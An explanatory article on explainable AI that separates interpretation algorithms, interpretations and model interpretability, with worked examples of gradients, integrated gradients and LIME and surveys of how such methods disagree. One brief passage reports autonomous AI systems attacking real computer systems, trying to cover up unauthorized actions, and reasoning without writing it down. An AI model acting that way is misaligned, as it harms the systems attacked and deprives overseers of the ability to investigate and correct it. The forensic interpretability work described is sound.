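# Interpretation algorithms, interpretations and model interpretability: three concepts in explainable AI

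## A model, the tool that examines it and what the tool reports

Explainable AI is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Words such as "interpretation", "explanation" and "interpretability" may refer to a tool that analyses a system, the result the tool produces, or how well people can understand the system itself. Telling these meanings apart requires some idea of what the system is.

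### Models, parameters and activations

A model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score for each of twenty kinds of object. A developer chooses the function's general form, which leaves many numbers, called parameters, to be set. A training procedure sets them by running examples through the function and adjusting the parameters whenever the output is wrong. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the same $f$ handles every new input.

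Some models are small enough to read. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a linear model that separates one species of iris from two others by the width $x_1$ and length $x_2$ of the sepals. Such a model computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

and the sign of the result gives the answer. It has three parameters, and in their example sepal width does the work for every flower alike. A non-linear classifier of the same flowers uses different combinations of width and length for different flowers. Ask which measurement matters to that classifier, and the only correct reply is another question: for which flower?

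A neural network is non-linear many times over. It consists of simple units called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron $j$ takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\rho$:

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ and constants $b_j$ are parameters, which are the same for every input, while the results $a_j are the network's activations, which change with the input. In a network for images, the early layers might come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer specifying them.

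### Why a deep network counts as a black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box, a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that its owner keeps secret. A secret function can be very simple, such as a short formula that a company doesn't publish. Deep networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity, even if their owners disclose them fully. Anyone can download an open network, print every parameter and compute every activation without knowing why it labelled a photograph "horse".

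Models are hard to interpret partly because of their size. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) uses the image classifier AlexNet, which has 62 million parameters, as its example of a complicated model. The general-purpose systems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have billions or trillions of parameters. They also spread information across many neurons, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour and often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

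The other part is that nobody designed the mechanism. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and they almost never understand what it produces. The result can be strange. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do this with simple carries, but researchers later found that the network used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves.

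As of late 2026, researchers disagree about how well people can understand neural networks. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field has been too pessimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary, fixable faults in their architecture and in the tools for studying them. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what most neurons respond to is not enough to explain why a network gave a particular answer. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile set more modest goals. It spent years trying to understand the mechanisms of networks in full, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now prioritizes work likely to help with AI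 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Why people ask for explanations

Zhang and colleagues sort the reasons into reliability, ethics and law, and science. A network can do well on a large test set and still fail unexpectedly outside it. Engineers who understand the network have a better chance of finding the fault, though Zhang and colleagues add that understanding does not by itself make the network more reliable. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, which is hard to do when nobody knows how the system reached them. Where a network outperforms older scientific models, it has presumably learned some regularity that scientists would like to know about.

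Rudin also gives an example from the American courts. COMPAS, a proprietary score that judges use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 items of data about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. Neither the judge nor the defendant can inspect the formula, so an error is hard to notice in its output.

A newer reason to interpret models is to investigate incidents involving AI systems that act on their own. Lindsey describes a growing need for this forensic work after such systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators can read what a model wrote while it worked, but recent models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down.

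A defendant contesting a score needs a true statement about one decision. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models wants to know which one its doctors will be able to follow, over thousands of patients. Both requests tend to be called "explainability", but they need different kinds of answer.

### Three concepts and their types

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable deep learning*, try to pull the words apart. The paper is a survey, which a group at the Chinese technology company Baidu first posted in 2021 and a journal published the following year. Its definitions come in words, but writing out what goes into each thing and what comes out makes the differences hard to miss:

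- The model $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$.
- An interpretation algorithm $A$ takes the model, usually an input, and some settings $s$, and returns an interpretation: $A(f, x, s) = e$.
- Interpretability assigns a degree to $f$. It has no $x$ in it, no $s$ and no $A$.

The tool $A$ is software written by someone else that a researcher applies to the model, and the interpretation $e$ is whatever the tool returns. It might be a heat map that colours the pixels of a photograph by their importance, a list of influential training examples, or a simpler model that imitates the original. Li and colleagues define an interpretation, in what they call a "very loose" definition, as any output of an interpretation algorithm that helps people understand the model. Taken literally, this would exclude a heat map that misleads everyone who sees it. But they also mention interpretations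 that fail to reveal the model's internals, so they evidently mean the word to cover bad outputs as well as good ones.

Model interpretability, in their account, is the degree to which people can predict or understand the model's results. They argue that it is the only one of the three concepts that is a property of the model. The types support this, because changing the tool, or changing its settings from ten altered copies of the photograph to a thousand, may change $e$ completely but leaves $f$ and all its parameters the same.

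Interpretability is a property of the model, but its degree depends on who is trying to understand the model. Li and colleagues grant that "understandable to a human" is a subjective notion, and a radiologist and a patient could reasonably rate the same model differently.

Even researchers who try to clarify these terms use them loosely. Li and colleagues treat "interpretation", "explanation" and "attribution" as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues treat "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" as synonyms, but they object to an earlier survey by Guidotti and colleagues for listing decision trees and heat maps alongside sensitivity analysis, because some of the entries are explanations ($e$) and others are methods for producing them ($A$). Rudin uses "explanation" more narrowly, for a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the behaviour of a black box. In the notation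 above, the second model is $e$, and the procedure that fits it is $A$.

### Trustworthiness as the link

For Li and colleagues, whether we can learn about $f$ from $e$ depends on the tool that produced $e$. They call an interpretation algorithm trustworthy if it "properly reveals the underlying rationale of a model making decisions".

The word "properly" matters because the rationale is inside the model, while the algorithm usually comes from outside and may have no part in the model's own computation, so its output can have little to do with the model. For example, some well-known algorithms returned much the same heat maps after experimenters had replaced parameters of the network with random numbers. A trustworthy algorithm also has to report bad reasoning as readily as good. If the model reached a wrong answer, or a right answer for a silly reason, $e$ should show that, even if people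 might have preferred something else. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish trustworthiness from plausibility, which concerns how an interpretation seems to people.

The trustworthiness condition covers only the information that an algorithm gives. A heat map is meant to show where in the image the evidence lies, so it can meet the condition without explaining what the network does with that evidence. An algorithm can therefore be trustworthy simply by giving very little information, though Li and colleagues note that such an algorithm would rarely be useful.

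They also admit that the definition is not mathematically rigorous, though they think the idea behind it is clear. The definition rules out an algorithm that ignores the model. But it does not help in choosing between two algorithms that both respond to the model and produce different heat maps for the same photograph, because it does not specify what a "rationale" is or how closely an interpretation must match it.

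### Two classifiers under one algorithm

To show what interpretability adds once the algorithm is trustworthy, Li and colleagues imagine using one such algorithm to find the pixels that each of two image classifiers relies on. The algorithm marks parts of the object for one classifier, and the background or some other object in the picture for the other. Both interpretations are faithful, meaning that each is accurate about its own model. But the classifier that uses parts of the object is easier to understand and therefore more interpretable. Because the algorithm was the same for both, this difference comes from the models.

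The example is hypothetical, but it closely resembles an earlier experiment. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep network with an older type of image classifier, the Fisher vector model. This model summarises a picture's local textures in one long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to the list. They tested both models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with twenty object classes. Their interpretation algorithm was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the image.

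The two models performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network, but their heat maps were very different. The deep network's heat map placed the relevance on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's placed almost all of it in the bottom left-hand corner, where a close look at the photograph revealed a small copyright tag. Nobody had noticed these tags in the collection of 9,963 images. In a later paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues, who include much of the same group, report that about a fifth of the horse pictures have one.

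The result for boats was similar, with the deep network's relevance on the boat and the Fisher vector model's on the water underneath. Bach and colleagues infer that the Fisher vector model would do much worse on boats out of the water. This seems likely, but they did not test it.

Before comparing the models, Bach and colleagues checked how reliable the algorithm's heat maps were for the Fisher vector model, to which they had just adapted the algorithm. They scrambled regions of each image, starting with those the heat map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the model's score fell. The score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order. This is a weak test, because a heat map can beat a random ordering and still be wrong about a good deal.

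Editing the photographs gave better evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" dropped substantially, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the heat maps to decide what to edit, but neither result depends on the heat maps being right. So the rule that one can judge $f$ through $e$ only if $A$ is trustworthy holds for judgements that rest on $e$ alone. Even a doubtful heat map can be useful when it suggests a decisive experiment that is easy to run.

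The horse case also casts doubt on the verdict in the imagined example. "If there is a tag in the corner, say horse" is a bad way to recognise horses, but it is very easy to understand, probably easier than anything the deep network does with the outline of an animal. Li and colleagues prefer the classifier that uses the object because its way of deciding is more direct to human understanding, and perhaps it is, for someone who sees the heat maps without knowing about the tag. But their example measures how closely a model matches the way people would do the task, which is different from how easily people can follow the model.

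We can also learn little about a whole model from one faithful heat map, because an interpretation $e$ usually concerns one input $x$, while interpretability concerns $f$ over all its inputs. The deep network that did well in the horse comparison had also come to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Its input had to be square, so the researchers padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps for all twenty classes by hand. They found it only when they ran a program that groups large numbers of heat maps by similarity.

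### Why the algorithm has to be tested before the model

The scheme leaves two things to evaluate, the algorithm and the model. Evaluating the algorithm means checking, across many models and inputs, whether its interpretations match what the models really do. An algorithm that passes can then be used to evaluate a model, by measuring how closely its interpretations of that model match something people understand, such as the outlines that human annotators have drawn around the objects.

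Bach and colleagues supply an early example of a measurement on the model. The photographs in their collection come with a box around each object. Write $R_p$ for the relevance of pixel $p$, $\bar{R}_{\text{in}}$ for the average of $R_p$ over the pixels inside the box, and $\bar{R}_{\text{out}}$ for the average over the pixels outside it. Their measure divides the outside average by the inside one:

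$$\mu = \bar{R}_{\text{out}} \,/\, \bar{R}_{\text{in}}$$

A high $\mu$ suggests that the model relies on context, and the Fisher vector model generally had a higher $\mu$ than the deep network, especially for boats and aeroplanes. The measure is rough, partly because the box around an object can include background, such as the sky around an aeroplane at take-off. The Fisher vector model also had a low $\mu$ for sheep because the wool is inside the box, although the heat maps suggest that it uses the wool's texture and ignores the animal's shape.

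Every $R_p$ in these averages comes from the interpretation algorithm, so Li and colleagues insist on testing the algorithm first. Suppose a tool ignores the model and highlights the largest object in any photograph. It would highlight the boat for both boat classifiers. Both models would get the same low $\mu$, and a researcher would conclude that they were equally easy to understand. The heat map for the deep network would be roughly correct, but only by luck. More careful human annotations could not fix the comparison, because the scores would contain no information about either model.

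The order matters only when people have to go through a tool. A short list of rules or a small decision tree needs no $A$, since people can understand it by reading it. Li and colleagues call such models fully interpretable, and they also exempt from the worry any model that bases its decisions on explanations it generates itself. Black-box networks are not exempt, and both evaluations are hard to carry out for them. There is no agreed definition of what to measure in an algorithm, and the usual machine learning scores, such as accuracy and precision, do not apply. Evaluating a model is hard because in most cases nobody can write down the true interpretation of a network's output, whereas annotators can label a photograph "horse" without much argument. Where human labels are possible, they cost too much to collect over large datasets.

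## How an interpretation algorithm produces an interpretation

The gradient, integrated gradients and LIME are widely used interpretation algorithms. Each produces a feature attribution, which gives every part of the input a number for its importance. What the numbers mean depends on the algorithm, and this is easiest to see on a model that people can understand without an interpretation algorithm.

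Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the formula

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.2\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's years in their current job and $x_2$ is their savings in thousands of pounds. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a function common in neural networks, equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The applicant therefore earns up to one point for the first year in the job, nothing for later years, and 0.2 points for every thousand pounds saved. Someone with two years in the job and £1,000 has the input $(2, 1)$ and scores 1.2. Which mattered more, the job or the savings?

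### The gradient

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each feature:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The algorithm needs one input and a differentiable model. For a neural network, software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers, as it does during training. The analyst chooses only which output to differentiate, such as the score for "horse", and how to display the result. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) squares each derivative, which removes its sign.

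At $(2, 1)$ the gradient is $(0, 0.2)$. The applicant is already past the one-year limit, so another month in the job adds nothing, while more savings would help. This is correct and useful to someone who wants a higher score, but it gives the job an importance of 0 even though the job supplied 1 of the applicant's 1.2 points. Montavon and colleagues describe the same problem for a network that detects cars. The gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

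Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a defect, and their example is the ReLU part of the lender's formula. They require a feature to get a non-zero number if an input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the outputs differ. The gradient can fail this requirement where the function is flat.

### Integrated gradients

The algorithm that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a second input that stands for the absence of information. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that feature has moved:

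$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is an applicant with no time in the job and no savings, $(0, 0)$. Along the path from the baseline to $(2, 1)$, the score rises with $x_1$ for the first half and doesn't change with $x_1$ after that. The average derivative is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. For savings, the derivative is 0.2 along the whole path and the distance is 1, which gives 0.2. The interpretation is $(1, 0.2)$, so time in the job is now the more important feature.

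The two numbers add up to 1.2, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

It also provides a check on the calculation. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and if the attributions don't add up to the right total, the analyst should use more points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5% of the total, and up to 1,000 for a translation network.

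Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each feature ½. The credits add up to 1 in both cases, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method seems "somewhat subjective". SHAP, a popular family of interpretation algorithms, estimates the Shapley value.

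The baseline is the setting that matters most. If the lender's analyst uses $(2, 0)$, an applicant with the same job history but no savings, then $x_1$ never changes and the result is $(0, 0.2)$. This result is also complete, because the two applicants' scores differ by 0.2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows a similar reversal for the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the baseline $(0, 0)$ splits the credit equally and $(1, 0)$ gives all of it to $x_2$.

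An image has no obviously correct baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero and carries no signal. They use a black image, but note that random noise would also qualify. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets exactly 0 against a black baseline, however much the network relies on it. When they applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions got positive numbers and the interiors got negative ones. Strictly, these numbers describe how the score changes as the whole photograph brightens from black, but Sundararajan and colleagues conclude from them that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion.

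### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model whose internals are secret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. A list $z$ of ones and zeros then describes an altered copy $x_z$, with 1 for each part that stays and 0 for each part that goes. In a photograph, a missing patch turns grey.
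2. Make many random copies and run the model on each one to get $f(x_z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original: $\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, x_z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$.
4. Fit a simple model $h(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ to the results by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - h(z)\big)^2$, with at most $K$ parts allowed a non-zero $w_i$.

The interpretation is the list of weights $w_i$. Each weight estimates how much the presence of a part raises the output, among copies similar to the original. In one example in the LIME paper, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either topic.

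Suppose that removing one of the loan applicant's features means setting it to 0. The four possible copies have scores of 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0, which $h(z) = z_1 + 0.2z_2$ fits perfectly. LIME then returns $(1, 0.2)$, the same as integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$, because the zeros act as a baseline.

For measured quantities, though, the standard choice is to draw random values from a bell curve around the input, according to El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. The ranking of the features then depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If the weighted copies have a standard deviation of $s$ around the applicant, then with enough copies the weight for the job is the share of copies with less than a year in the job, which is 0.16 for $s = 1$ and 0.31 for $s = 2$. The weight for savings is 0.2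 in both cases, so savings rank first in the narrower neighbourhood and the job ranks first in the wider one. In a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME returns almost the same numbers as the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the samples are not guaranteed to leave the flat part of the function.

LIME's user also chooses whether to fit the simple model to raw scores or probabilities, which changes what the weights mean, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Repeated runs can differ because the copies are random, a source of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. The copies may also be impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues studied classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic, where a random copy might combine one protocol with settings that exist only in another. In six of their twelve tests, standard LIME listed the same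 top features on every run. When they changed the sampling and repaired copies that broke the protocol rules, the average overlap between runs in those six tests fell to 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME drew its copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the chosen parts can't express some of the model's behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, a linear $h$ may not fit it well. They suggest measuring how well $h$ fits the copies and showing the result to the user. This is sensible but doesn't catch every problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that recoding numerical features into bins changed LIME's attributions while the quality of the fit stayed essentially constant.

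### One readable model, several answers

All the results so far concern the same applicant and the same formula:

| Algorithm and settings | Job | Savings | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.2 | Points per extra year or extra £1,000, for small changes |
| Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 0.2 | Points gained over someone with no time in the job and no savings |
| Integrated gradients from $(2, 0)$ | 0 | 0.2 | Points gained over someone with the same job history and no savings |
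| LIME, removed features set to 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Points lost by setting a feature to 0 |
| LIME, bell curve with $s = 1$ | 0.16 | 0.2 | Average slope among fairly similar applicants |
| LIME, bell curve with $s = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.2 | Average slope among a wider range of applicants |

The most important feature changes from row to row, although the model is one line that anyone can read, so the model's opacity cannot explain the disagreement. No algorithm has made a mistake either, since every row is true when read with its settings. Reporting only that "the job had no importance" can mislead readers because it leaves those settings out. Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind published attributions.

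The reverse also happens, and one interpretation can fit two different models. Imagine a second lender who gives everyone the first point and ignores the job completely:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1 + 0.2\,x_2$$

Our applicant scores 1.2 with this lender too, and the gradient is again $(0, 0.2)$. Integrated gradients from $(2, 0)$ also gives the same result for both lenders. But an applicant with the same savings who had just started a job would score 0.2 with the first lender and 1.2 with the second. An analyst who has only the gradient cannot tell which lender it came from, even though it is accurate for both.

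Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ does separate them, because it gives $(0, 0.2)$ for $g$. It would fail on other pairs, since it uses only the gradients along one straight line and cannot distinguish models that differ only elsewhere.

The lenders can also get different attributions when $f$ and $g$ give every applicant the same score. This happens if everyone in the data has been in their job for at least a year. Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ then credits the job with 1 point under $f$ and none under $g$. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially when one was built from decision trees and the other was linear.

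### Sorting the algorithms

Li and colleagues classify interpretation algorithms in three ways. The first is by the form of the output. In all the examples above, the output is the importance of features, but it can also be a new example that shows how the model responds, an account of the steps in the model's reasoning, or information about the training data. Influence functions, for instance, estimate which training examples were most responsible for a prediction.

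The second is the type of model the algorithm can handle. LIME works on any model. The gradient and integrated gradients work only on differentiable models, and other algorithms work only on models with a particular design, such as networks for images.

The third is the relation between the algorithm and the model, which has four options:

- **Closed-form:** the algorithm derives a formula from the model. A class activation map, for example, shows which regions of an image count towards a class $c$. Certain image networks end with a set of grids of activations $a_k$, and the classifier already has a weight $w_k^c$ for each grid. The map is just the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k^c\, a_k(u, v)$ at each position $(u, v)$.
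- **Dependence:** the algorithm adds new operations to the trained model, as integrated gradients does when it differentiates the model at many points.
- **Proxy:** the algorithm builds a simpler stand-in for the model. In LIME this is $h$.
- **Composition:** the algorithm is a component of the model, usually learned in training. An example is a language model that learns to write a reason together with each answer.

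The boundary between the closed-form and dependence relations is blurry, and Li and colleagues list some families of algorithms under both. In the proxy relation, a second model $h$ may approximate the original model $f$ poorly, so a person reading LIME's weights needs to know how well $h$ matches $f$. The gradient involves no such approximation, though people can still misread it.

### How often algorithms disagree in practice

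Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used interpretation algorithms at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several algorithms on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the algorithms disagree. They meant that the top features differed, came in a different order, or pushed the prediction in opposite directions. They did not count differences in the raw numbers, because nearly all of them thought that numbers from different algorithms were not comparable.

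Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. Feature agreement is the share of features that two interpretations $e_a$ and $e_b$ have in common among their top $k$:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(e_a) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(e_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. They also used rank correlation, which is 1 when two algorithms order the features identically, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

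Researchers compared six algorithms, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. On a network that classified news articles, most pairs of algorithms had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for some of the defendants. Feature agreement for the top five facts was higher, but two lists of five from a set of seven must share at least three, so this measure cannot fall below 0.6. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting interpretations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite algorithm, or said they didn't know what to do.

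Later studies still find plenty of disagreement between algorithms. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran five algorithms on a language model that sorts medical abstracts, and compared the 20 most important words from each. On average, two lists had eight or nine words in common, an overlap of 0.27 as a share of all the words on either list. They also conclude that algorithms agree more where the model is more accurate. That is possible, but they compared only five abstracts, one per category, and the model had classified all five correctly.

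How much interpretation algorithms disagree depends a good deal on the measure. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compares three algorithms on 200 small images of clothing. Integrated gradients is closer to LIME (0.63) than to SHAP (0.37) by rank correlation, but closer to SHAP (0.34 against 0.28) by overlap among the top tenth of pixels. In a credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, yet LIME's top feature ranked only eleventh in SHAP. The most worrying case may be *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, where LIME and SHAP largely agreed on each feature's importance but agreed on its direction only about half the time. A clinician could learn from both algorithms that a test result mattered and still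 not know whether it pointed towards the disease.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model, since the disagreement for their neural network was similar to or stronger than that for a simple logistic regression. The evidence is mixed. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* reports a rank correlation between SHAP and LIME of 0.24 for a single decision tree, which should be the easiest of its four models to read, and between 0.72 and 0.83 for three models that each combine many trees. However, the study compared LIME's results for selected inputs with SHAP's ranking for the model as a whole, and that mismatch may explain some of the disagreement.

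Some algorithms do agree closely. *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* reports rank correlations of 0.88 or more between SHAP, integrated gradients and a method that shuffles one feature at a time, all applied to a model that forecasts temperatures in data centres. The correlations for LIME were noticeably lower.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.137 between LIME and SHAP for one neural network. On the same data and network, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the input with a baseline, had a correlation above 0.91 once the researchers chose the baseline for both by the same rule. The shared baseline seems to account for part of that agreement. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either algorithm is right, because a badly chosen baseline could distort both results in the same way.

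## What it means for a model to be interpretable

People can read the lender's formula from the previous section without any tool, so it should count as interpretable under any sensible definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, drew on a dictionary to define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in terms people can understand. Li and colleagues adopt this definition and add, in brackets, that the ability belongs to the model.

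Doshi-Velez and Kim meant their definition as a starting point. They complained that researchers mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". That standard has some merit, since people are the right judges of what people can understand, but it gives no way to compare the interpretability of a short list of rules with that of a linear model. Their definition leaves open whether someone has to understand the whole model, its parts, or how it was trained.

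### Three kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency requires that people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example by proving that it always arrives at the same solution.

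The lender's formula is both simulatable and decomposable. Anyone can do the sum, and the formula adds 0.2 for each thousand pounds of savings. Now suppose the lender buys its data from a broker who labels the columns V17 and V32. The formula is still simulatable because the sum is just as easy, but it is no longer decomposable because nobody can say what quantity the 0.2 multiplies. Lipton makes the same criticism of linear models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

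*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta et al., 2019) arranges the three properties as a hierarchy, in which a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The V17 formula doesn't fit this hierarchy unless simulating a model means understanding each step as well as carrying it out.

Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton defines it, concerns the procedure that produces $f$ rather than $f$ itself. Two developers could reach the same formula, one by a procedure with a proof behind it and the other by trial and error. Later authors have changed the meaning. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), the term covers how the model itself gets from input to output. A nearest-neighbour model qualifies because it simply finds the most similar known case and copies its label.

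### Five leaves and five thousand

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A loan officer could memorize a tree with five leaves, which has four questions, but not one with 5,000 leaves, which has 4,999.

If the larger tree is well balanced, each applicant faces at most 13 of those questions. At ten seconds per question, a person could check one prediction in about two minutes, but would need almost 14 hours to read the whole tree. Some properties of the model can only be checked using the whole tree. For example, to find out whether higher savings ever lower an applicant's score, someone would have to compare leaves from all over it.

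Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. He concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, including linear models, rule lists and decision trees, and that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Li and colleagues accept this point, and their list of fully interpretable models requires a limited number of rules, a depth-limited tree or a sparse linear model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of such models, also caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. The cap has to be low because a tree with 13 levels of questions can have 8,192 leaves.

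How small a model must be depends on what counts as a "reasonable" time, which Lipton concedes is subjective, though he expects the limits of human thought to keep disagreement within several orders of magnitude. This doesn't help much with the two trees, which are only three orders of magnitude apart, but it settles extreme cases such as AlexNet, which has 62 million parameters. Counting parts is also a crude measure because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, people group information into larger units, so a clinician may take in a whole family of diseases as one item. They also see no obvious way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.

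### Does interpretability belong to the model?

Pruning a large decision tree to five leaves makes it easier for everyone to understand, even though the readers and their tools stay the same. This supports Li and colleagues' view that interpretability depends on the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) likewise treats interpretability as mainly a matter of the model's form. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. The paper allows for exceptions, since a parameter of exactly zero can make a model simpler.

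"Form" here has to mean more than the function $f$. Someone could add redundant questions to the five-leaf tree until it had 5,000 leaves and still gave each applicant the same answer as before. The tree would still compute $f$, but nobody could read it. If interpretability is a property, it belongs to the particular way a model computes $f$.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, deny that interpretability is a property of models in isolation. They use "intelligibility" for the whole family of terms, and argue that it has value only when it helps people reach their goals. In face recognition, for example, a person the system identifies wants to know which changes to the picture would have changed the result. The operator needs to know what a match means and in which conditions the system works. An engineer improving the system needs to know how its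 internal steps produce the output. Zhou and Danks think that test queries can make even a deep network intelligible to the person identified, but that existing methods almost never make one intelligible to the engineer.

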